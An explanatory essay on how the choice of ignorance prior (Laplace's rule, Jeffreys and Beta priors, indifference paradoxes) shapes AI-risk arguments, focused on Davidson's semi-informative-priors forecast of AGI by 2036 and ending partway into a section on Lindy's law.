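# How the choice of ignorance prior shapes arguments about AI risk

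## What an ignorance prior is and why it matters when evidence is thin

In Bayesian reasoning, a prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. An ignorance prior is meant to express that the person knows little or nothing about the matter. People often start from such a prior when they forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human) or estimate how likely AI is to end in catastrophe. Either event would be the first of its kind, so nobody can look up how often it has happened before.

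The probability a person starts with can determine the conclusion they reach. Suppose two people read the same arguments that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, and agree on how strong each argument is. If one starts at 0.01% and the other at 10%, the first can finish at about 0.2% and the second at about 69% without either making an arithmetic error.

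The calculation rests on Bayes's theorem. In the notation of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, the probability of a hypothesis h in the light of evidence e is p(e | h) × p(h) / p(e). Write the same formula for the case where h is false, divide the first by the second, and p(e) cancels. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

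Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Both readers in the example put it at 20.

| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after a Bayes factor of 20 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 20 to 9,999 | 0.2% |
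| 1% | 1 to 99 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

More arguments of the same strength will not bring the two readers' odds closer together. As long as they agree on each new Bayes factor, both multiply their odds by the same number, so the second reader's odds stay 1,111 times the first's. To reach even odds, the first reader needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 9,999, while the second needs only 9. To make progress on their disagreement, they have to discuss their priors and where a person who knows little ought to start.

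### Laplace's rule of succession

One long-standing answer is to assign equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference. If a prize is behind one of three doors, each door gets a probability of 1/3, and few people would object. For a catastrophe that either happens or does not, the same reasoning gives 50%, regardless of how many years have already passed without one.

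The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), applied indifference to an event's unknown chance rather than to its outcomes, which let past observations affect predictions. His example was the sunrise, as predicted by someone who knows nothing about the heavens except whether the sun rose on each past day. This person assumes the sun has the same chance p of rising every day, independently of the other days. Because they have no idea what p is, they spread their belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

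The rest is a short calculation. For any fixed p, the chance of m sunrises in a row is p multiplied by itself m times. Averaging that over every value of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/(m + 1), the area under the curve. The chance of m + 1 sunrises in a row is, by the same step, 1/(m + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance of one more sunrise after m of them:

(m + 1)/(m + 2)

After three sunrises, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 4/5 that the sun will rise again. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* points out that this is more sensible than the raw frequency, which would already make the next sunrise certain. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next morning at 1,826,214 to 1.

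Laplace has perhaps been ridiculed more for this sentence than for any other, according to Zabell (1989) in *The Rule of Succession*, a history of the formula. Ristad (1995) calculated in *A Natural Law of Succession* that, on Laplace's figure, the sun is over five times more likely to fail to rise tomorrow than a ticket is to win New Jersey's "Pick 6" lottery. But Laplace immediately added that the odds of a sunrise are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. His figure was for someone who knows only how many times the sun has risen. Few people who reason about AI are in that position, and much of the argument over the rule concerns how much else they know.

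Doubts about the even spread are older than Laplace's book. Thomas Bayes made the same assumption in an essay that his friend Richard Price published in 1764, after Bayes's death. Price reported that Bayes had come to suspect that not everyone would find the assumption reasonable.

Another worry is that it may not make sense to assign a probability to an unknown probability. A finite version of the rule avoids this question. It uses an urn with a fixed number of balls, each black or white, and treats every possible number of black balls as equally likely. Zabell shows that if the first m balls drawn without replacement are all black, the chance that the next is black is still (m + 1)/(m + 2), however many balls the urn held.

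Arguments about AI usually apply the rule to a run of failures, because the event in question has not happened yet. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

### Priors as imagined observations

The formula has a handy reading. It is what a person would get from plain frequencies if, before the first real trial, they had already seen one success and one failure. Changing the number of imagined observations gives a whole family of priors. Statisticians write them Beta(a, b), where a is the number of imagined successes and b the number of imagined failures, and neither needs to be a whole number. The weight on each value of p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). After s real successes and f real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

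(a + s)/(a + b + s + f)

Laplace's uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). The Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, is Beta(0.5, 0.5). It puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1. For example, it gives a probability of about 6% that p is below 0.01, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. It also adds only half an imagined success to the data, so the estimate falls faster than under the uniform prior during a run of failures, reaching 1/(2n + 2) after n of them.

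The Haldane prior is Beta(0, 0), which adds no imagined observations. Its estimate is the raw frequency of successes, so after one failure and no successes the estimate is zero. The prior is not a true probability distribution, because the area under its curve is infinite, and updating it produces one only after at least one success and one failure. It is therefore no use for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened.

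The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures. It equals the share of imagined successes, a/(a + b), which is 1/2 for both Laplace and Jeffreys. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keynes thought this exposed a contradiction in Laplace's rule, because the derivation assumes the chance is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1, yet with no observations the formula gives exactly 1/2. "Contradiction" seems too strong, since 1/2 is the average of a chance spread evenly over that range. But a person who adopts the uniform prior in order to claim no knowledge still commits to even odds on the first attempt, which is a bold claim for an ambitious research project. Davidson, who applied the rule to AGI, therefore let the first-trial probability vary.

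### Why indifference gives more than one answer

The uniform prior is hard to defend as the only even-handed choice, because spreading probability evenly over one quantity spreads it unevenly over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. If we spread probability evenly over side length, the chance that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over face area instead, the chance is 1/4, because a cube with a 1/2-foot side has a face area of 1/4 square foot.

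Someone who spreads belief evenly over side length answers 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 1 square foot, and a cube with a side of 1/2 foot has a face of 1/4 square foot, so spreading belief evenly over face area gives 1/4. The same cube has a volume of 1/8 cubic foot, so spreading belief evenly over volume gives 1/8. Nothing in the description of the factory favours length over area or volume.

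The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had raised the same difficulty in 1888. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if "random" means picking the chord's endpoints evenly around the circle, 1/2 if it means picking its distance from the centre evenly, and 1/4 if it means picking its midpoint evenly over the disc. Keynes tried to avoid such cases by restricting the principle of indifference to a finite list of alternatives that cannot be split further. For a continuous quantity, he proposed cutting the range into a finite number of segments, but this leaves open how many segments to use and where to cut.

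An unknown chance is also a continuous quantity, so the ignorance priors in the previous section have the same problem as the cube factory. If an event has a chance p each year, the average wait for it is 1/p years. Consider two people who would both say they have no idea what p is. The first has a uniform prior over p and is therefore 99% sure that the average wait is under a century, since only values of p below 0.01 make it longer. The second spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude of the average wait, from one year to a million. Four of these six orders of magnitude lie above a century, so the second person gives a 67% probability to an average wait of more than a century, compared with the first person's 1%.

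The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle by requiring that someone with the same knowledge in two problems assign the same probabilities in both. If a problem leaves a detail unspecified, such as the unit of measurement, the answer must not depend on that detail. For the chord problem, Jaynes argued that the answer should not depend on the circle's size or position, and that only 1/2 meets this condition.

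For the cubes, indifference about scale suggests spreading probability evenly over doublings, so a side between 1/4 and 1/2 foot is as likely as one between 1/2 and 1 foot. If the smallest cube has a side of 1/8 foot, there are three doublings up to 1 foot. Two of them are below 1/2 foot, so the probability that the side is shorter than 1/2 foot is 2/3. Face areas span six doublings, four of them below the cut-off, and volumes span nine, six of them below, so all three descriptions now give 2/3.

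But the original story had no smallest cube, and the answer depends on the size chosen for it. With a smallest side of 1/1,024 foot, the answer is 9/10. With no smallest side, there are infinitely many doublings, and nobody can spread a total probability of 1 evenly over them. Likewise, capping the waiting time at a thousand years rather than a million changes the 67% to 33%. Jaynes's condition removes the arbitrary choice between length, area and volume, but an ignorant person must still choose where the range ends, and has no better basis for that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the condition as progress on problems where exactly one assignment satisfies it, but notes that not every problem is like that.

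Jeffreys had a related aim, and built his prior to come out the same whether one works with the chance of success, the odds or the average wait. But it depends on the design of the experiment. The prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5) if the experimenter fixes the number of trials in advance, and Beta(0, 0.5) if the experimenter plans to continue until the first success. Under Beta(0, 0.5), as with the Haldane prior, the estimated chance of success is zero after any run of failures. Research towards AGI is arguably more like the open-ended design.

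Some critics conclude that a person in complete ignorance should hold a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 1, rather than a single number. This is candid, but someone who starts from the full range learns nothing from any finite amount of evidence and would need some other way to reach a decision. For example, a Bayes factor of 20 turns a range of 0.01% to 50% into a range of 0.2% to 95%, but it leaves a range of 0 to 1 unchanged.

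### Which past cases count

A base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, might replace an ignorance prior, but it depends on which set, or reference class, one chooses. Suppose that 60% of 60-year-old men live to 80, compared with 40% of smokers that age and 75% of marathon runners. A 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to all three groups, and each gives a different estimate of his chance of reaching 80. The class could be narrowed to marathon runners who smoke and share his diet and family history, but it would soon shrink to a handful of people, and eventually to him alone.

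Philosophers used to treat this mainly as a defect of the frequency interpretation, which defines a probability as a frequency within a class, but Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations also have the problem. The cube factory illustrates it for the classical interpretation, which Laplace held, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, probability measures how far evidence supports a hypothesis, and in Rudolf Carnap's system that support varies with the language used to state the hypothesis. Subjectivists, for whom probability is degree of belief, meet the problem once they ask that beliefs match known frequencies, because they then have to choose which frequencies. Hájek allows that some versions of these views avoid the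 problem, but argues that they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's inferences or actions.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The arrival of AGI and human extinction are both individual cases. Reference classes also enter arguments that use no record of past events. Some doomsday arguments rest on the self-sampling assumption, under which observers reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers in their reference class, and someone has to decide who belongs to that class.

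### When data overrule the prior

The choice of prior matters little when data are plentiful, because most reasonable priors lead to nearly the same answer. The table below compares Laplace's prior and the Jeffreys prior with Beta(1, 999), which gives a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000 and might suit someone who expects a long wait. Seventy trials is roughly one for each year since AI research began in 1956.

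| Prior | Before any trial | After 100,000 trials with 30,000 successes | After 70 failures | After 100,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 2 | 30.0% | 1 in 72 | 1 in 100,002 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 2 | 30.0% | 1 in 142 | 1 in 200,002 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 1 in 1,000 | 29.7% | 1 in 1,070 | 1 in 101,000 |

After 30,000 recorded successes, people whose initial estimates differed by a factor of 500 end up within a third of a percentage point of each other. After 70 failures, their estimates still differ by up to a factor of 15. Davidson's formula for a record of only failures gives the chance of success after n of them as 1/(N + n/v), where 1/N is the first-trial probability and v is the number of imagined successes. The failures hardly change the estimate while n/v is small compared with N, so 70 failures have little effect on someone who expected to need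 a thousand trials.

A much longer run of failures reduces the influence of N, but not that of v. After 100,000 failures Laplace's estimate is still twice that of Jeffreys, and it would still be twice as high after a billion. This is because the numerator of the Beta formula adds real successes to imagined ones, so when there are no real successes, it comes entirely from the prior.

Although both estimates are tiny by then, the factor of two between them matters over long horizons. Under Laplace's prior, the chance that n failures in a row will stretch to N in a row is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After 70 failures, there is an even chance of a success within the next 71 trials. (Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted, follows the same pattern.) Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance is about 29%. The two figures stay near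 50% and 29% as the record grows, provided that the horizon grows in proportion.

Under the same formula, the chance of an unbroken run of failures falls towards zero as N increases, so a person with Laplace's prior is certain that the event will happen eventually. With this prior, no finite record can support a claim of "always" or "never", which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) calls the confirmation problem. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau) recounts that in 1932 the British scientist proposed a rule, distinct from the Haldane prior, that gives such claims a positive probability.

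Setting aside part of the prior for the possibility that p is exactly zero has the same effect. If half of the prior goes there and the rest is spread evenly, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2)². For 70 failures that is 1 in 5,184, compared with Laplace's 1 in 72. Even a tenth set aside for "never" lowers Laplace's figure to 1 in 640. The same tenth matters far less for someone with the Beta(1, 999) prior, whose estimate falls from 1 in 1,070 to roughly 1 in 1,200. Under Laplace's prior, 70 straight failures had a probability of only 1 in 71, so they are strong evidence that success is impossible. Someone with the Beta(1, 999) prior expected a long wait and gave those failures a probability of 93%, so for that person they are hardly any evidence of impossibility.

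## Laplace's rule applied to the arrival of human-level AI

In 2021 Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should believe about the arrival of AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began with a conference at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns how much research and computing power went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson counts programs as AGI only if they cost no more than paying a human to do the same work. Most of his forecasts give the probability of AGI by the end of 2036.

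### The plain rule

By the end of 2020, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives the next year a 1/66 chance of success, or 1.5%. To get the chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

Every number between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. This gives about an 80% chance of no AGI by 2036, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by then.

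Davidson thought this was too high because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance (1 − 1/11) of arriving in the first ten. The Jeffreys prior still gives 82% for the first ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and people already knew this in 1956. Someone who uses Laplace's rule ignores that knowledge, so their only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived so far. A lower starting probability would also make their estimate for next year lower.

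He also objected that the answer for the first ten years depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The same arithmetic gives the 2036 forecasts in the last column.

| Length of a trial | AGI within the first ten years | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |

Switching from years to months barely changes the forecast for 2036, because it multiplies both the past failures and the future trials by 12, and after a long record the forecast depends almost entirely on their ratio. The objection about units is therefore a good reason to distrust what Laplace's rule implies about 1956, but it does not by itself show that the 20% forecast is wrong.

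Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil have proposed a time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, which does not depend on the unit at all. One way to arrive at such a rule is to make the trials shorter and shorter. With k trials a year, the chance that a record of T years without success lasts another t years is (kT + 1)/(kT + kt + 1). As k grows, the 1s stop mattering and the chance becomes

T/(T + t)

With T = 64 and t = 16, this is 80%, whatever the unit of time. But the formula does not resolve Davidson's first objection. It gives a 50% chance of success in the next year after one year of failure, and in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. Davidson considers such estimates reasonable late in a long search but unreasonable near its start. At T = 0, the formula gives a 100% chance of success within any period, however short.

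### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule but varied four of its inputs: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes (the imagined successes of the Beta priors), the start date from which failures count, and the trial definition, which sets the unit for counting them. He first varied one input at a time, keeping the other three at their values in the plain calculation.

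| Input | Value in the plain rule | Range tested | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/2 | 1/2 to 1/10,000 | 20% down to 1 in 1,000 |
| Virtual successes | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 11% to 20% |
| Start date | 1956 | 1800 to 2000 | 7% to 43% |
| Trial definition | Calendar year | Several, based on time, researchers or compute | 14% to 71% |

The 1 in 1,000 figure is rough; the exact result for a first-trial probability of 1/10,000 is about 1 in 630. Changing any other input still could not make the forecast nearly that small.

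By Davidson's formula, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). His preferred values are N = 300, for a first-trial probability of 1/300, and v = 1, for one virtual success. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance that all 16 years fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

which is 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. The calculation has a shortcut when v = 1. The chance of success within the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m), which here is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 16/379.

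To choose v, Davidson considered how much a run of failures should lower someone's probability estimate. Suppose they start with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and then see 50 failures. With v = 0.1, their estimate drops to 1/600, which he thought was too low, since 50 failures would not much surprise someone who expected to wait about a century. With v = 10, even 100 failures lower it only to 1/110, which he thought was too small a change. He settled on a range of 0.5 to 1. When the first-trial probability is 1/300, the forecast varies only from 3.6% to 4.2% across this range.

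The start date also matters less when the first-trial probability is low, because the forecaster already expected failures. Under the plain rule, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 20% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same change raises it from 4.2% to 4.8%.

Counting every year since 5000 BC as one trial, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since the first civilizations, lowers the forecast to about 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age brought much less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted each year by progress in frontier countries, measured by growth in French GDP per person, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounted to only 139 modern years, and the forecast became 3.1%.

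### How he chose 1 in 300

Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from four reference classes, each of which includes AGI under a different description.

| Reference class | Evidence or assumption | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 |
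| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten such projects, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two such events in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures resolved per year | About 1/170 |

He gave the most weight to the technologies that scientific fields set out to build. The conjectures had the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He thought all four arguments were fairly weak, and that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. His preferred range was 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives forecasts of 1.5% to 8.9%.

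History plays a smaller part in this than the table might suggest. The 11 technologies in the first row all succeeded, so their median of 75 years leaves out every field that is still trying or has given up. Davidson tried to correct for this by judging that such a field has a 25% chance of reaching its goal within 100 years. With v = 1, that corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300, because 100/(299 + 100) is about 25%. The more optimistic estimate of 1/50 comes from a 50% chance within 50 years. Someone who disagrees with the 4.2% forecast can therefore compare Davidson's judgment with the chance they would have given AI researchers, in 1956, of succeeding by 2056.

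That question is hard to answer honestly after the fact. Anyone choosing a first-trial probability in 2021 already knew about the 64 years of failure. If knowing this led them to choose a lower number, they counted the failures twice, once in the prior and once in the update.

### Counting researchers and compute

The field of AI was much larger in 2020 than in 1960, so a calendar year may be a poor unit of effort. Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years (years of work by one researcher) so far. He rejected counting each researcher-year as a trial because, if the number of researchers keeps growing exponentially, the chance of success in the coming year never falls, even after a thousand years of failure.

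He based this definition on a standard economic model of research. If A is the level of AI technology and L is the number of researchers, the model gives the rate of progress as

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. Studies of research in the twentieth century suggest that φ is below 1. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time shows that A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. A 1% increase in R therefore always raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, it raises A by about 2%. Davidson then assumed that every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which means that every 1% increase in R does too.

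To carry over his estimate of 1/300, he assumed that it described a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for US research between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, which gives about two and a half times as many 1% increases per year as 4.3% growth does. The 64 years up to 2020 therefore count as about 160 years of 4.3% growth, and the next 16 as about 40. The shortcut gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth increases the number of past failures, but it also adds enough future trials to nearly double the forecast.

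Compute, the amount of calculation used to develop an AI system, had grown faster still. Here a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run to date. Davidson assumed that five doublings of compute count as one doubling of researcher-years, based on an OpenAI analysis of how quickly better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for an image-recognition test. Each doubling of compute is then equivalent to about 3.3 ordinary years. Compute doubled roughly 59 times between $1 of computing in 1956 and the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which cost about $4.6 million. Those doublings are equivalent to 194 ordinary years. The forecast depends on how much developers spend by 2036. If the largest run costs $100 million, the added compute is equivalent to 37 more ordinary years and the chance of AGI is 7%, while a $100 billion run would bring the total to 69 more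 years and the chance to 12%.

Davidson's central estimate for compute was higher, at 15%, because he averaged this method with three others based on biology. In one of them, he assumed that AGI would need at least as much compute as a human brain uses in two weeks, and probably no more than all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history used. He set aside 20% for AGI needing more than this upper amount and spread the rest evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. This gives 15% with a $100 million run and 29% with a $100 billion run, about twice the previous figures. Much of the difference comes from the start date, because developers had only recently passed the two-week mark by 2020, so few failures counted against AGI.

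The table shows his forecasts for 2036 under each trial definition. The low column combines low first-trial probabilities with cautious growth forecasts, and the high column combines high first-trial probabilities with aggressive growth forecasts.

| Trial definition | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
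| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

### The combined forecast

Davidson combined the trial definitions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updated these weights on the failure to build AGI by 2020, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. More pessimistic and more optimistic choices of inputs and weights gave 1% and 18%. His central forecast for AGI by 2100 was 20%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer of the report, gives a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a median date after 2100.

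Updating the weights can change the forecast substantially. Suppose someone starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, counting each calendar year as a trial. The chance of 64 straight failures is 12% under the first, 61% under the second and 94% under the third. After those failures, the weight on 1/10 falls from a third to 7%, and the probability of human-level AI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

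If AGI might be impossible, a higher first-trial probability can lead to a lower forecast. Suppose that in 1956 someone gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and uses Laplace's rule for the remaining 80%. Laplace's rule assigns a probability of only 1/65 to 64 straight years of failure, so by 2020 this person is 94% sure that AGI is impossible and gives it a 1% chance of arriving by 2036. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 29%, and the forecast is 6.3%. Davidson took this as a reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20, since he did not think anyone should conclude from 64 years of failure that AGI is impossible.

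He also concluded that the failures so far cannot justify a very low forecast. Someone whose only reason for doubt is the record since 1956 arrives at 20%, or about 7% if they also count failures since 5000 BC, weighted by technological progress. To arrive at 1% or 2%, they must either give much weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible or have expected, before the research began, that it would take many centuries.

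### Objections to the model

Some critics reject the idea of repeated trials with a constant chance of success. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however many inventors tried. The chance of success was zero for centuries, rose as people learned about electricity and materials, and was high by the late nineteenth century. On this view, a "first trial" has no clear meaning, and its probability can't be used to estimate the chance of success in later trials.

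Defenders of the model reply that Thomas Edison's search for a good filament did resemble buying lottery tickets, because his team tested thousands of plant materials without knowing which would work. But critics point out that this search came at the end of a much longer effort. The example supports assuming a constant chance of success over a few years, not over the many decades that Davidson's calculation requires.

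Davidson agreed that the assumption is unrealistic and tested how much it matters. In one alternative, AGI requires several independent achievements, so success is very unlikely in the early years. He kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%, and the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because lowering the chance of success in the 1950s and 1960s, while keeping the century's total fixed, raises the chance in later decades. In another version, the steps must happen in order, and the yearly chances after 50 years were within about a factor of two of the original.

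These results hold only for someone who does not know how many steps are left. Someone who knows that three independent achievements are still missing, and applies Laplace's rule to each with 64 failures, would put the chance of all three by 2036 at 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. The light bulb example has the same limitation in reverse. Historians can tell with hindsight when the chance of success began to rise, but a forecaster in 1800 could not have inferred it from a count of past failures.

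The complaint about the first trial is easier to answer. Davidson chose a chance of success over 50 or 100 years and worked backwards to the first-trial probability, rather than trying to observe how often projects succeed in their first year. The first-trial probability is therefore mostly a convenient way to state how long someone expects to wait. With v = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a median wait of 299 years. This also answers his own objection about units, because a person who switches from years to months keeps the same median wait and lowers the first-trial probability to match.

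Another worry is that the same method could give a sizeable probability to absurd events, such as someone finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replied that the inputs would be different because no serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people have been failing to find it for much longer, and there is better reason to think it impossible. This is fair, but it means that the result depends mostly on the forecaster's judgment about what is absurd.

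One academic reviewer thought a central estimate of around 7% was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but would not have bet on it. He doubted that anyone could list all the relevant factors, which might include a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it from getting AGI first. He also objected to using a single probability, because it hides how unsure the forecaster is. He preferred a set of weighted probabilities and a decision rule that uses the whole set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that models using sets of probabilities have a long history.

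Whether people average conflicting forecasts or try to limit their worst regret can change what they should do. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally credible forecasts, one is that AGI is near and four are that it is far away. Averaging them gives investing an expected value of 3/5, so not investing is better. But someone who wants to limit their worst regret will invest, because investing when AGI is far away loses 1 compared with the better choice, while not investing when AGI is near loses 2.

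### What the forecast leaves out

Davidson deliberately excluded most of what people argue about in debates over AI timelines. The person in isolation does not know what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving or what AI researchers expect. They cannot estimate what fraction of the work is done, or compare AI systems with the brain. Davidson admitted that his compute estimates partly break these rules, since they use figures for the brain and for algorithmic progress. He expected readers to treat the result as a starting point and update it. In 2021 he thought the most obvious update was to lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, because the systems of the time were far from it.

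Surveys of AI experts already gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than Davidson did. So did a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much compute AGI would need by comparison with biology. A commenter in the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that Cotra's report had a median of roughly 30 years and that Davidson's timeline was significantly longer.

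Davidson also calculated that his central forecast falls from 8.0% to 4.6% if there is no AGI by 2025, mostly because five of the 16 years have passed. If each calendar year counts as a trial and there is no AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with ten trials left through 2036. The plain Laplace rule then gives a 12% (10/81) probability of AGI by 2036, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 2.6% (10/379).

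These figures are far below the forecast of anyone who, in late 2026, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. That forecast can still be consistent with them, because it also uses the evidence that Davidson left out, such as the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which the evaluation organization METR tracks. Moving from 4.6% to 50% requires a Bayes factor of about 21, meaning that this evidence must be about 21 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it will not. Starting from the plain rule's 12% requires a factor of about 7, and starting from 2.6% requires about 37.

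Someone who has followed AI closely since 2021 might well think the evidence is that strong, but their conclusion would still depend on the first-trial probability they chose. A Bayes factor of 20 raises the plain rule's 12% to 74%, and the 2.6% to 35%.

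## Lindy's law applied to how long AI progress will continue

Much of the evidence that Davidson left out is the trend of AI systems completing longer and longer tasks. How much this should raise a forecast for AGI depends on how long the trend will continue. People without a theory of AI progress sometimes estimate this using Lindy's law, expecting the trend to continue for about as long as it already has. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot named the law in 1982 after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen featured in a 1964 anecdote about predicting how long comedians' careers will last.

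### Deriving the law

In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) sets out a derivation by the astrophysicist Richard Gott. Suppose something has lasted t years so far and will last T years in total. Gott assumed that a person who knows nothing about T should give each doubling of T equal probability, as in the cube example, so the prior density is proportional to 1/T. He also assumed that the person comes across the thing at a random moment in its life, so every age t from 0 to T is equally likely, with density 1/T.

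Multiplying the two gives a posterior density proportional to 1/T² for every T above t, and zero below it. The area under this curve from t upwards is 1/t, and the area from t + r upwards is 1/(t + r). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the thing will last at least r more years:

t/(t + r)

This is the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule again, with the end of a trend in place of the arrival of AGI. Setting r equal to t gives 1/2, so the median remaining life equals the current age. The remaining life has a 95% chance of being between t/39 and 39t. Gott first used the method in 1969 on the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. He also applied the formula to humanity's future, measured in births.

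Lindy's law gives a trend that has lasted t years a 50% chance of lasting another t years, a 10% chance of lasting another 9t, and a 1% chance of lasting another 99t. These chances fall so slowly that the mean remaining life is infinite, so the common statement that "on average, it will last as long again" is true of the median but not the mean. For the mean to equal the current age, as in Mandelbrot's version, the chance of lasting r more years must be (t/(t + r))². Ord points out that the two versions are incompatible. For a trend that is seven years old, the median version gives a 22% chance of ending within two years, and the mean version gives 40%.

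### Scott Alexander's two forecasts

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the law to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He was answering people who dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress because every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens. He agreed that exponentials eventually flatten, but objected that this fact can't be used to predict when. Forecasters repeatedly predicted that a trend was about to level off, at the United Nations for falling birth rates and in the energy field for growth in solar power, but both trends continued.

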